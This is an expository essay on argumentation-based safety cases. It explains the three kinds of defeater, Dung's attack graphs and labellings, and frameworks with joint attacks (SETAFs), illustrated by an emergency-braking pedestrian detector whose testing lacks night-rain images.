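# Joint attacks and defeaters in argumentation-based safety cases

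## Safety cases, defeaters and attack graphs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt some part of that argument. Engineers look for defeaters so that they can answer them, but once a case has a few dozen, some of them replies to others, it is hard to tell which claims still stand. Abstract argumentation, a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, represents each argument as a point and each attack as an arrow, and gives rules for working out which arguments survive. The original theory has trouble with joint-only defeaters, which undermine a claim only when combined with another fact. Later researchers added joint attacks, made by several arguments together, to handle these.

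### What a safety case contains

An assurance case is a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment (SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, 2021, *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3*). A safety case is an assurance case about safety. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) lists nuclear energy, offshore development, aviation and railways among the industries that have long used safety cases, and proposes a template for arguing that an AI model cannot give much help to cyberattackers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses methods from safety-critical engineering to rework the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched for frontier models.

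A safety case consists of claims, evidence and inference steps. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. The top claim is the one the case is meant to establish. It is usually too broad to test directly, so the author breaks it into subclaims, and those into further subclaims, until each is specific enough to check against evidence. Evidence includes test logs, analyses and review records. An inference step connects each claim to the items directly beneath it and gives the reason for thinking they are enough to support it.

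A pedestrian detector makes a convenient example, because a complete public safety case for one exists. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, wrote it for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator and that its developers say nobody should ever put in a real vehicle. One of their requirements is that the detector's miss rate must not exceed 7% for pedestrians within 50 metres. A fragment with three nodes, modelled on that requirement but moved from the simulator to the road, looks like this:

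- Top claim: in the permitted operating conditions, the detector misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- Subclaim: on the verification images, the detector misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- Evidence: the log of the test run on the verification images.

The step from the log to the subclaim requires only that the log is accurate and belongs to the right detector. Moving from the subclaim to the top claim takes a much stronger assumption, that the miss rate measured in testing holds on the road.

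The size depends on the operating conditions and on the images. Borg and colleagues deliberately limited the conditions to rural single-lane roads, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. They also kept the verification images separate from the training images. They took eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue and ran each through 616 scenarios with different walking speeds, angles and distances. They used three figures in the development data and three others (a woman in business dress, a child and a male construction worker) in the verification data. Even this restricted system needed 34 separate documents and data sets to support its safety case.

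Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, uses rectangles for claims, circles for references to evidence, and parallelograms between claims and their subclaims to describe the reasoning. A line from a claim to its subclaims asserts that the subclaims suffice to establish the claim. The working group adds that drawing the line does not make this true, and leaves readers to judge whether it is.

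Whether the subclaims should guarantee the claim is disputed. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, accepts that a step from evidence to a claim always falls short of proof, but recommends that every step from subclaims to a claim be deductive, so that the claim cannot be false if the subclaims are true. The fragment above fails this standard. To meet it, the fragment would need a further subclaim, something like "the verification images represent the permitted operating conditions", and support for that subclaim. Rushby insists on deductive steps because if a step has an admitted gap, nobody can say how large the gap is. Such steps may be very hard to write for a real system, but Rushby answers that the difficulty may be genuine, in which case a looser step only hides it.

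### Three kinds of defeater

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe a conventional assurance case as a positive argument. Their paper, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explains how one current assurance method handles doubt. Defeaters are objections to such an argument. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein hold in *Eliminative Induction* that there are only three types, which differ in what they attack.

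A rebutting defeater gives a counterexample to a claim. For the detector, it might be track trials in clear daylight in which the system missed one in five pedestrians within 50 metres. If those trials are sound, the top claim is false, even if the argument for it looked good.

An undermining defeater raises doubts about a piece of evidence. For example, the test log might come from an older version of the detector than the one in the vehicle. The log may then be accurate but provide no evidence about the system under review.

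An undercutting defeater attacks the inference rather than the premises, by naming circumstances in which the premises are true but the conclusion is still in doubt. For example, the verification images show only three human figures, and people on real roads vary much more. The simulator's catalogue has no girls and no female road workers. The detector may well have met its target on the verification images, but the result may not carry over to real roads.

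Goodenough and colleagues illustrate the same distinctions with the field's stock example, the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. "Tweety is a penguin" rebuts the conclusion, "Tweety is a bat" undermines the premise, and "Tweety is a juvenile" undercuts the rule, since a young bird of a flying species may not be able to fly yet.

A defeater's target determines what the engineer has to do next and what a reviewer has learned. If a rebuttal succeeds, the claim is false, and the engineer has to change the system or weaken the claim. If the evidence is undermined, a fresh test run may be enough. If the inference is undercut, the engineer needs additional evidence of a different kind or a narrower claim. In these last two cases, the claim has lost its support but may still be true.

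The syntax rules of eliminative argumentation, which grew out of this work, make the same distinction. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) extracted these rules from the method's documentation. Rebutting defeaters attach to claims and undercutting defeaters to inference rules, and both begin with "Unless". Undermining defeaters attach to evidence and begin with "But". An inference rule that is a tautology has its own marker and can have no undercutting defeater. This fits Rushby's point about deduction, since an inference with no gap leaves nothing to undercut.

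In a set of argument templates for autonomous systems with learned components, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use only two kinds of defeater, reasons to believe the opposite of the conclusion and reasons to doubt the conclusion. Gohar (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sorts defeaters from real software cases into seven broad categories to make the search for them less haphazard. Sorting defeaters by target is more useful than either of these for studying how an attack spreads through an argument, because it identifies which part of the argument is attacked.

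Defeaters can have defeaters of their own. Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a medical device's keypad. The claim is that the key markings are unambiguous, and the evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities. An undercutting defeater is that the review process may have been deficient. The reply is that the process followed accepted practice for design reviews of this type. If the reply is good, the defeater fails, and the review supports the claim again. This is easy to see with one claim, one doubt and one reply, but with two hundred of each, working out which claims are supported takes a procedure.

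### Dung's attack graph

Dung's theory provides such a procedure, although it was not designed for engineers. Rushby remarked in 2015 that argumentation and assurance had developed separately. He found no mention of assurance or safety cases in more than 1,000 articles in the journal *Argumentation*.

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out to formalise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. His example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first blames the second's government for blocking negotiations by not recognising the first's. The second replies that the lack of recognition is mutual. Neither can win yet, since each argument attacks the other. The first then adds that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If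 the exchange stops there, the first speaker has won, whatever an outsider thinks of the accusation, because the second has not answered the last argument.

An attack graph is a pair (Ar, att), where Ar is a set of arguments and att ⊆ Ar × Ar is a set of ordered pairs of arguments. The pair (x, y) belongs to att when x attacks y. An argument's content and internal structure play no part in the calculation.

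A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set S defends an argument x if, for every attacker y of x, some member of S attacks y. Dung calls a set admissible if it is conflict-free and defends each of its members, two properties that any position a reasonable person could hold ought to have.

Later authors found it convenient to express the same ideas with labels. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, use three: in (accepted), out (rejected) and undecided. A labelling gives every argument exactly one of these, and it is complete when it obeys two rules throughout the graph:

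1. An argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out.
2. An argument is out exactly when at least one of its attackers is in.

An argument is labelled "in" (accepted) if all its attackers are out, and "out" (rejected) if at least one attacker is in. An argument that meets neither condition is undecided. An argument with no attackers is therefore always in.

A graph may have several complete labellings. The most cautious is the grounded labelling, which accepts only the arguments that every complete labelling accepts. Every graph has exactly one grounded labelling, and for a finite graph it can be computed in rounds. The first round labels every argument that has no attackers "in" and every argument they attack "out". Each later round labels "in" any remaining argument whose attackers are all "out", then labels "out" every argument that the newly accepted ones attack. When a round changes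 nothing, any arguments still unlabelled are undecided.

Take three arguments about the pedestrian detector:

- z: the detector meets its 7% target, because the verification test shows that it does.
- y: the test log comes from an older version of the detector.
- x: the build records show that the tested version and the released version are identical.

Here x attacks y, and y attacks z. In the first round, x is in because it has no attackers, and y is out because x attacks it. In the second round, z is in because its only attacker, y, is out. Every argument now has a label, so the grounded labelling is x in, y out, z in.

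Dung's own definition reaches the same result using sets. Write F(S) for the set of all arguments that S defends. The empty set defends only arguments that have no attackers, so F(∅) = {x}. The set {x} defends x, which has no attackers, and z, because x attacks z's only attacker, so F({x}) = {x, z}. Applying F again gives F({x, z}) = {x, z}, so {x, z} is a fixed point. The smallest fixed point of F is the grounded extension, and its members are exactly the arguments that the grounded labelling marks in.

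Without x, y would have no attackers and would be in, so z would be out. When x is added, y is out and z is in again, without any new argument in z's favour. This is called reinstatement, where an argument regains acceptance because its attacker is no longer accepted. The keypad reply reinstates the expert review in the same way.

The undecided label appears when attacks form a cycle that no outside argument breaks. For example, two test teams might report incompatible miss rates, each arguing that the other's camera was out of calibration. Each argument is attacked, but only by an argument that is itself attacked, so the grounded labelling leaves both undecided. A preferred labelling accepts as much as the two rules allow, so this graph has two preferred labellings, one accepting each team's argument. A stable labelling is a complete labelling that leaves nothing undecided. Some graphs have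 no stable labelling, such as a ring of three arguments in which each attacks the next.

Rushby sees no role for this sort of calculation in the final evaluation of an assurance case. He argues that if reviewers find that evidence is incomplete or disputed, they should resolve the problem, record how they resolved it, and then reason deductively as usual, rather than compute a reasonable conclusion despite the problem. He does allow that one might investigate by proposing defeaters and calculating their consequences. His position seems right but incomplete. Somebody has to check whether the tested and released versions are identical, because a labelling can't establish that. But working out what follows from the answer requires a graph that contains the right attacks.

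Each arrow in the graph runs from a single argument to a single argument. Baroni and colleagues point out that this was a departure from Vreeswijk's work, published in 1993, which let a set of arguments attack another argument collectively. Dung also writes of a set attacking an argument, but he means only that some member of the set attacks it. Together with the second labelling rule, this means that one accepted attacker is always enough to reject its target. Suppose a reviewer notices that the detector's test set has no images of rain at night, and draws an arrow from that fact to the claim that the miss rate measured in testing holds on the road. The fact is true and nothing attacks it, so the claim is out, even for a vehicle that will never drive in rain at night. If the reviewer leaves the arrow off, the claim stays in, even for a vehicle that will drive in those conditions. Dung's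 graph cannot show two arguments attacking a claim jointly, although GSN can show two subclaims supporting a claim jointly, with lines that form what the working group calls an "indivisible combination".

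## Defeaters that work only in combination

Whether the missing images of night rain matter depends on when the vehicle will drive, so the reviewer's objection has two parts, and a single arrow cannot represent the second. A set of two or more considerations is a joint-only defeater of a claim if the claim falls to the whole set but survives every proper subset, meaning any selection that leaves out at least one member, including the empty selection. A claim "falls" if the considerations show it to be false or remove the reason for believing it. Two considerations have three proper subsets and three have seven, so a reviewer can test small sets by hand.

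### The rain example

The example uses three statements about the pedestrian detector:

- C: the miss rate measured in testing holds on the road.
- A: the test set has no images of rain at night.
- B: the vehicle will drive in rain at night.

C is the claim, and {A, B} is the suspected joint-only defeater, where A is that the detector was not tested in night rain and B is that the vehicle will drive in it. If neither is true, C stands. If only A is true, C still stands because the vehicle will never meet the untested conditions. Borg and colleagues, for example, did not need night-rain images for SMIRK because they restricted it to clear daytime weather. If only B is true, C stands because the measured miss rate already reflects night rain. If both are true, the measured rate leaves out conditions the vehicle will meet, and the test no longer justifies C.

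Leaving a consideration out has to mean supposing it false, not just failing to mention it. A reviewer who knows A but has not yet asked about B has good reason to be uneasy, but at that point has only a question for the operator. In a real review, A should probably read "too few images", because a single photograph of a wet street at midnight would make the current wording false without giving C any more support.

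Together, A and B undercut the inference from the test results to the detector's performance on the road. They do not rebut C, because the detector may be just as good in night rain as in any other weather. To respond, the engineer only needs to make one of them false, either A, by collecting rainy night images and running the test again, or B, by keeping the vehicle off the road on wet nights.

### Examples from argumentation theory and law

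Nielsen and Parsons, in *A generalization of Dung's Abstract Framework for Argumentation*, argued in 2006 that Dung's theory should let a set of arguments attack together. In one of their examples, the argument under attack is that Joe has no arms, so he cannot use a hammer, so he did not hammer a nail into Jack's antique coffee table. The attacking facts are that Joe does not like Jack and that there is a nail in the table. Joe's dislike is relevant only if there is a nail to explain, and the nail alone gives no particular reason to suspect Joe. Together they support the claim that Joe did it, which contradicts the argument's conclusion, so this is a joint rebuttal. The case is weak because Joe has no arms, but Nielsen and Parsons give arguments no numerical strength, and the example only has to show the form of the attack.

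Their other example is a joint undercut. Someone argues that God is all good because the Bible says so. The objections are that humans wrote the Bible and that humans are fallible. Neither objection weakens the argument alone, because the human authors might have been infallible, or fallible humans might not have written the text. Nielsen and Parsons point out that even together, the two facts do not imply that God is not all good. They only weaken the step from the text to the conclusion. Many readers will feel that human authorship is enough of an objection by itself, probably because they take human fallibility for granted.

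Bikakis, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Attacks and Accrual in Argumentation Frameworks*, list four bars to marriage under UK law as it stood in early 2020: being under 16, being closely related to the partner, not being single, and being under 18 without permission from parents or guardians. Neither part of the last bar is enough alone, since a 17-year-old with permission could marry, and so could a 30-year-old without it. Bikakis and colleagues keep the two parts separate rather than treating "under 18 without permission" as one fact, because being under 18 is enough by itself to rule out voting. They also suggest that lack of permission is a context in which being under 18 counts against the right to marry. B could likewise be the context in which A matters, although the subset test treats A and B alike.

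The law has since changed. The *Marriage and Civil Partnership (Minimum Age) Act 2022* applies mainly to England and Wales, and a government press release, *Legal age of marriage in England and Wales rises to 18* (2023), announced that 16- and 17-year-olds could no longer marry there. Being under 18 is now a sufficient bar there, with or without parental consent, so the pair of defeaters fails the test even if nothing about a particular couple has changed.

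### Similar patterns

Several defeaters may each defeat a claim on their own. Under the 2020 rules, a 15-year-old who already had a spouse faced two bars to marriage, and a divorce would have removed only one. Similarly, the detector's test log might come from an older version, and the verification images might show too few kinds of people. The engineer has to answer both objections, whereas answering one is enough for A and B, which work only jointly. If a reviewer mistakes a joint-only defeater for two separate ones, the engineer does unnecessary work. Mistaking two separate defeaters for a joint-only one is worse, because the engineer fixes one problem and the other still defeats the claim.

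Weak reasons that add up are harder to distinguish from joint-only defeaters. *“Adding Up” Reasons* discusses a case of Nair's in which a traveller must pay a toll to cross a bridge. On the other side are a cinema and a restaurant, and crossing is worth the toll only if he can visit both. So only the two attractions together defeat the claim "crossing is not worth the toll", just as only A and B together defeat C.

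The subset test cannot separate these cases, so the reviewer also has to ask whether one member would suffice if it were stronger or the opposition weaker. A better film might justify the toll by itself, and with no toll, the cinema would be reason enough to cross. Prakken, in *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning*, assumes that when reasons add up, any one of them is sufficient if nothing opposes it. Walton and Gordon (2017) similarly describe cumulative arguments as ones in which each premise alone lends some support. A is already as strong as it can be, since the test set has no images of night rain, yet it does C no harm if the vehicle never drives in night rain. The coffee table is the least clear example by this standard, because a nail in the table casts at least a little suspicion on anyone who could have put it there.

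Bikakis and colleagues distinguish joint attacks by requiring that every member be essential and that strengths play no part. The second condition does most to distinguish them, because both attractions are essential in the toll bridge example too. Reasons can also lose their force when combined. In Prakken's example, either heat or rain alone defeats a runner's plan to go out, but the two together do not, because the runner finds the combination pleasant.

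An objection may also depend on an assumption already stated in the safety case. Imagine two safety cases for the same vehicle on the same roads. The first includes rain at night in its list of permitted operating conditions, and the vehicle is scheduled to run in all permitted weather. Its author is committed to B, so the reviewer needs to add only A. The second lists road types and speeds but not weather, so the reviewer has to establish B from another source, perhaps the operator's winter timetable. A is therefore a single defeater of the argument in the first case and half of a joint-only defeater in the second.

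Stating an assumption explicitly does not always reduce the number of premises an objection needs. Nielsen and Parsons consider adding to the argument about God a presumption that the Bible is trustworthy on all matters, so that objectors can attack it directly. They dislike this solution partly because someone would have to identify every such assumption. Objectors would also still need both premises, that humans wrote the Bible and that humans are fallible, to cast doubt on the presumption.

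When a defeater is itself defeated, the outcome also depends on a second fact, but that fact restores the claim, as the build records did when the test log came from an older version of the detector. The objection about the log defeats that claim unless the build records are added, whereas A defeats C only when B is added. A reply of this kind can also answer the rain objection. Let E be the statement that the permitted operating conditions exclude rain. E is a reason to reject B, though not a conclusive one, since a shower can start while a vehicle is already on the road. If B is rejected, A no longer defeats C.

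Some cases look joint-only until one examines the background. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* retells one from the philosopher Michael Bergmann. A man believes that his cousin Maggie is at her boyfriend's house because the boyfriend told him so. His younger brother tells him that if their sister says Maggie is in the basement, this will be code for Maggie being at the boyfriend's house. The sister says it, and his belief is not defeated. Then his reliable older brother tells him that the code was a prank, and his belief is defeated. With the code story in the background, the sister's remark and the older brother's report pass the subset test. But if nobody had told the code story, the sister's remark would have been enough to defeat the belief. The younger brother disabled this single defeater, and the older brother restored it. A is different because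 it never defeated C without B, so B has no defeating power to restore.

### Redundant support

Joint-only defeaters also arise when a claim has more support than it needs. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, gives the relevant rule: apart from premises that are simply given, a conclusion is undefeated if and only if at least one undefeated argument supports it. (John Pollock was a philosopher who worked on reasoning that new information can overturn. His own term "collective defeat" means something else, a deadlock like the one between the two test teams with incompatible miss rates.)

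Suppose two lines of evidence support the claim that the detector meets its 7% target, and either would be enough. One is the test on the verification images. The other is a series of track trials with dummies. Now consider two defeaters:

- d₁: the log of the image test comes from an older version of the detector.
- d₂: the cars in the track trials had better cameras than the production car.

The track trials still support the claim if only d₁ is true, and the image test still supports it if only d₂ is true. If both are true, neither supports the claim, so {d₁, d₂} is a joint-only defeater.

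However serious the fault in the log (d₁) is, it does not affect the track trials, so the joint defeat is not a matter of weak reasons adding up. Someone who thinks that two lines of evidence support a claim more strongly than one will say that d₁ alone reduces confidence in the claim somewhat, which seems right. Pollock's rule does not account for this reduction, and he acknowledges that his treatment works only when all reasons are equally good.

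The pair also differs from {A, B} because d₁ and d₂ each defeat a whole argument, while A and B defeat nothing separately. The claim falls because no argument for it is left. Single attacks can therefore represent the situation, as long as each line of evidence has its own node and the reviewer checks whether at least one of those nodes is labelled in.

d₁ and d₂ are joint-only because either line would be enough to support the claim. If the image test covered only adults and the track trials covered only children, the claim would need both lines, and either defeater alone would defeat it. With three sufficient lines, defeating the claim would take a defeater for each. If two separate lines have three possible faults each, and any fault is enough to defeat its line, there are nine joint-only pairs. But one fault may affect both lines. If the engineers also ran the track trials with the older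 version, that single mistake would defeat both lines and therefore the claim.

Physical systems have the same kind of redundancy. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) give the example of a system designed to tolerate two faults, where the remaining doubt is whether more than two will occur. If the system keeps working after any two of three particular faults but stops after all three, those three faults are a joint-only defeater of the claim that it keeps working. However, Bloomfield and Rushby object to alternative lines of support within the argument itself.

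### Whether every defeater is joint

Pollock's definition of a defeater seems to make a category for defeaters that work only in combination pointless. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga quotes the 1986 version in an *Appendix* on Pollock's theory of justification. If P is a reason for someone to believe Q, then R defeats that reason exactly when R is logically consistent with P and the conjunction P&R is not a reason for that person to believe Q.

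In Plantinga's example, a man at a party introduces himself as Alexander Hamilton. His introduction (P) is a reason to believe that this is his name (Q). Then a friend explains that he is a practical joker whose real first name is Melvin (R). P is still true, because he did introduce himself as Alexander, but P and R together are no reason to believe Q. McGrath (2021) explains in *Undercutting Defeat* that Pollock and Joseph Cruz kept this structure in 1999 but defined reasons and defeaters as mental states, and asked whether the combined state was still a reason to believe Q.

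Pollock's definition considers a defeater R in conjunction with P, the reason for believing Q, but this does not make every defeater joint. The set {P, R} fails the subset test because Q does not survive with R alone, having lost the support that P gave it. It is also odd to count P as part of an attack on Q when P is the reason for believing Q. The definition includes P because a defeater needs an argument to defeat, and P is already part of that argument.

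The subset test should therefore count only what the attacker has to add. Let T be what the target argument already contains and D be what the attacker adds. D is a joint-only defeater if it has at least two members, T together with any proper subset of D still supports the claim, and T together with all of D does not. In the party example, T contains the man's introduction and D contains only his real name. A polling example in Sturgeon, *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, works the same way. A pollster finds that 87% of a random sample of 1,000 Texas voters say they will vote Republican, and infers that roughly 87% of Texans will. T contains the poll result, and D contains only the discovery that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin. In the rain example, T contains the test result and the step that applies it to the road, and D is {A, B}.

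It is not always clear what belongs to T, because people leave things out when they give reasons. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist named Herbert says that not all swans are white. The full reason for believing him has three premises: he said it, he is an ornithologist, and ornithologists are reliable about birds. In conversation, most people would give only the first. Pollock recommends writing out the full reason, and in a safety case this can change how many facts a reviewer has to add to make an objection. For example, the objection that the test log comes from an older version of the detector might combine the facts that the log is from version 3 and that the vehicle has version 4. If the safety case already includes the vehicle's version, the reviewer has to add only the first fact. Otherwise the reviewer has to add both, and they form a joint-only defeater.

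The objection has some force against dividing D. Herbert's testimony needs all three of its premises to count against the claim that all swans are white, so anyone who splits an argument finely enough can make it look joint. Pollock's definition does not prevent this, since R can be a single proposition or a long conjunction. The reason Bikakis and colleagues give for separating age from permission suggests dividing an objection when one of its parts is also needed elsewhere. It also makes sense to divide an objection when different people can answer its parts. The team that collected the images can check A, and whoever plans the routes can answer B.

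Sturgeon raises a more difficult problem, which concerns only undercutting defeaters. On his view, as McGrath reports it, an undercutting defeater works only in combination with a belief about where one's conclusion came from. McGrath adapts Sturgeon's example of a milk taster who thinks she judges milk by taste but in fact judges it by smell. Someone misleadingly tells her that she is hallucinating smells. Sturgeon thinks her belief that the milk is fine remains justified unless she also realises that she was relying on smell.

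Albert Casullo rejects this account in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018). McGrath sides with Pollock on beliefs inferred from other beliefs, but agrees with Sturgeon that Pollock's account has difficulty with beliefs that come directly from experience. A safety case consists of inferences, so on McGrath's view its undercutting defeaters need no extra belief about sources. Even if Sturgeon is right about inferences too, the safety case already documents which evidence supports which claim, so the extra belief would belong to T and the reviewer would not have to add it.

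## Attacks by sets of arguments

An attack has to start from A and B together to represent the rain objection. Nielsen and Parsons extended Dung's theory to allow such attacks and otherwise stayed as close to the original as they could, even numbering their definitions and theorems to match his. They already needed attacks by several arguments on one because they had been working on arguments about Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of probabilities in which several variables can act on one other variable.

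### Definition and extensions

A framework with sets of attacking arguments (SETAF) is a pair (Ar, att), where Ar is a set of arguments, as in Dung's graph, and att is the attack relation. Each attack pairs a non-empty set of arguments with a single target, so att is a subset of (2^Ar \ {∅}) × Ar, where 2^Ar is the set of all subsets of Ar. In the rain example, Ar = {A, B, C} and the only attack is ({A, B}, C). A SETAF in which every attacking set has one member is an ordinary attack graph.

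A set S attacks an argument x if some subset of S is paired with x in att. For example, {A, B, E} attacks C because it contains both A and B, but {A} alone does not attack C. S attacks another set if it attacks at least one of its members.

If a reviewer enters both ({A}, C) and ({A, B}, C), the second attack is redundant because A alone attacks C. *On the Equivalence between Logic Programming and SETAF* (Alcântara, Cordeiro and Sá, 2024) rules out such redundant attacks by requiring every attacking set to be minimal. Under that convention, an attack by two or more arguments has the form of a joint-only defeater, since the whole set attacks the claim and no proper subset does.

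Nielsen and Parsons exclude the empty set as an attacker. Caminada, König and colleagues (2024), in *Attack Semantics and Collective Attacks Revisited*, allow it so that they can mark an argument as rejected from the start. They prove that deleting every such argument, along with the attacks it takes part in, leaves an equivalent framework that fits Nielsen and Parsons's definition.

A set is conflict-free if it does not attack itself, so it cannot contain both an attacking set and its target. In the rain example, {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} are conflict-free but {A, B, C} is not, so a reviewer can consistently accept any two of the statements but not all three. Checking arguments singly and in pairs finds every conflict in an ordinary graph but would find none in this example.

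S defends x if, for every set that attacks x, S attacks at least one member of that set. Attacking one member is enough because the joint attack requires every member.

The characteristic function F(S) is again the set of all arguments that S defends. A conflict-free set S is a complete extension if F(S) = S, and the grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. Nothing attacks A or B, so F(∅) = {A, B}. This set does not defend C, because it would have to attack A or B to do so. Applying F again therefore gives {A, B}, which is the grounded extension.

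If we add E, the statement that the permitted operating conditions exclude rain, and the attack ({E}, B), then F(∅) = {A, E}. Since E attacks B, the set {A, E} defends C. Applying F again gives the grounded extension {A, C, E}, so C is accepted again even though A is still accepted.

### Labelling the rain example

Giorgos Flouris and Antonis Bikakis extended the three labels to SETAFs in 2019. Bikakis and colleagues give their rule for complete labellings, which has the same form as the one for ordinary graphs:

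1. An argument is in exactly when every set that attacks it has at least one member that is out.
2. An argument is out exactly when at least one set that attacks it has all its members in.

Any other argument is undecided. The rule gives C a label in each of four situations:

- **A and B unchallenged.** Both are in, so the attacking set is wholly in and C is out.
- **E attacks B.** E is in and B is out. The attacking set now has a member that is out, so C is in.
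- **A removed.** The engineer has added images of rain at night, so A is false. It comes off the graph and takes the joint attack with it. C has no attackers left and is in.
- **B undecided.** The engineer finds two signed versions of the operating conditions, one that excludes rain (E) and one that permits it (G). E and G attack each other, and E attacks B. The grounded labelling leaves E, G and B undecided. The set {A, B} then has no member that is out and is not wholly in, so C is undecided too.

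The last graph also has two preferred labellings. In one, E is in, B is out and C is in. In the other, G is in, E is out, B is in and C is out. Finding out which version is in force would therefore settle whether C is in or out. B is undecided here because two documents conflict. If nobody had examined B, it would have no attackers and would be in.

As long as {A, B} is the only set that attacks C, the labels of A and B determine the label of C:

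| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| in | in | out |
| in | undecided | undecided |
| in | out | in |
| undecided | in | undecided |
| undecided | undecided | undecided |
| undecided | out | in |
| out | in | in |
| out | undecided | in |
| out | out | in |

C is "out" in one row, "undecided" in three and "in" in the other five. If "in" means true, "out" means false and "undecided" means unknown, the last column gives the truth values of "not both A and B" in three-valued logic. With 1 for "in", ½ for "undecided" and 0 for "out", C = 1 − min(A, B). When several sets attack the same claim, its value is 1 minus the largest of the sets' minimum values.

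If the reviewer had drawn separate arrows from A and from B, the formula would be 1 − max(A, B). C would then be out in five rows and undecided in three, and the last row would be the only one where C is in. The two versions agree in three of the nine rows, so a reviewer who picks the wrong one will get the wrong label in the other six. The joint version also saves work, because a reviewer who has refuted A doesn't need B's label to determine C's.

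The table can be too cautious when A and B are connected. Suppose the operator has a rule that the vehicle goes out on wet nights only after the test set includes images of night rain. A and B then cannot both hold, so the reviewer draws an attack in each direction between them. The grounded labelling leaves A, B and C undecided. But one preferred labelling rejects A and the other rejects B, so both label C as in. The grounded labelling differs because C's label is calculated from the separate labels of A and B, which do not show that the two exclude each other. A reviewer who suspects such a connection should also check the preferred labellings.

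The three-valued reading connects SETAFs to logic programming. A normal logic program is a list of rules such as "c if a and not b", where "not b" holds when the program cannot establish b. The rain example becomes a program with A and B as facts and two rules for C: "C if not A" and "C if not B". Alcântara and colleagues translate programs into SETAFs and back, and prove that the main kinds of labelling match the main kinds of three-valued model. They conclude that the two are "essentially the same formalism". Existing solvers for logic programs can therefore do the labelling, and the ASPARTIX system, which Bikakis and colleagues describe, uses one to evaluate SETAFs.

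### Attacks on sets

In a SETAF, several arguments can attack together, but each attack has only one target. Nielsen and Parsons considered allowing sets as targets too, but found this unnecessary. An attack on a set can mean two things, and they take the names for both from Bart Verheij, whose earlier system included such attacks.

In collective defeat, every target is defeated once all the attackers are in. For example, running both the image test and the track trials with an older version of the detector undermines both. The reviewer represents this by entering a separate attack on each target. Bikakis and colleagues explain, however, that in Verheij's own system, CumulA, an attack on a group lapses if something else has already defeated one member. The track trials would then escape the objection about the older version merely because the image test had failed for some other reason, which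 seems wrong.

In indeterministic defeat, at least one target has to go, but the attack leaves open which. Consider three statements about the detector's computer:

- X: in bench tests, the computer could not process full-resolution images at 30 frames a second.
- P: the detector uses full-resolution images.
- Q: the detector processes 30 frames a second.

An argument X may be compatible with P alone and with Q alone, but not with P and Q together. Nielsen and Parsons handle such cases by choosing one target and moving the other targets to the attacking side, which here gives the attack ({X, Q}, P). This prevents X, P and Q from all being accepted, without adding any new arguments.

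However, because nothing attacks Q, this single attack leaves Q in and P out, as if someone had decided that the frame rate mattered more than the resolution. Bikakis and colleagues instead use one attack for each target, ({X, Q}, P) and ({X, P}, Q). The grounded labelling then leaves P and Q undecided, and each of the two preferred labellings rejects one of them. This version is better for a safety case because the bench tests give no reason to prefer either P or Q, and an engineer should make that choice openly.

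Nielsen and Parsons do not quite follow their own procedure in their example. The claim that Joe loves all animals is supposed to attack the pair "Joe does not like Jack" and "Jack is a rabbit", so under the procedure one member of the pair should become the target. Instead, they have the pair attack the claim that Joe loves all animals. Any two of these three statements count against the third, so the facts do not determine which one should be the target. A neutral version would need three attacks, one from each pair on the remaining statement, and its grounded labelling would leave all three undecided.

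The rain example does not have this problem, even though A, B and C also cannot all be accepted. A and B jointly attack C, but C does not attack either of them, because it gives no reason to doubt what is in the test set or where the vehicle will go.

### What carries over from Dung

Nielsen and Parsons proved a counterpart for each of Dung's general results about attack graphs. The central one, Dung's Fundamental Lemma, concerns admissible sets, which are conflict-free sets that defend all their members. If S is admissible and defends x, then S ∪ {x} is also admissible and still defends everything else that S defended. A reviewer can therefore build up an acceptable position one argument at a time without retracting any.

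The only difficult part of the proof is showing that S ∪ {x} does not attack itself. Suppose some set T inside S ∪ {x} attacks a member of S ∪ {x}. S defends that member, so S attacks some argument t in T. If t is in S, then S attacks itself, which contradicts the assumption that S is conflict-free. Otherwise t is x, so some subset of S attacks x. Since S defends x, it must attack a member of that subset, so S again attacks itself. Joint attacks make little difference to the reasoning, because defending an argument still requires attacking only one member of each set that attacks it.

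Several familiar facts follow:

- Every SETAF has at least one preferred extension, and every admissible set is part of one.
- Adding arguments to a set never makes it defend fewer arguments. The grounded extension therefore exists, is unique, and is contained in every complete extension.
- Every stable extension is preferred, but some preferred extensions are not stable.

The most useful result for safety cases is that a well-founded SETAF has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. Nielsen and Parsons call a SETAF well-founded if there is no infinite sequence of sets in which each set is a minimal attack on a member of the one before. In a finite framework, this means that following attacks backwards never leads in a circle. The rain example is well-founded with or without E, so its labels do not depend on how cautious the reviewer chooses to be. That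 choice mattered only when the two versions of the operating conditions attacked each other.

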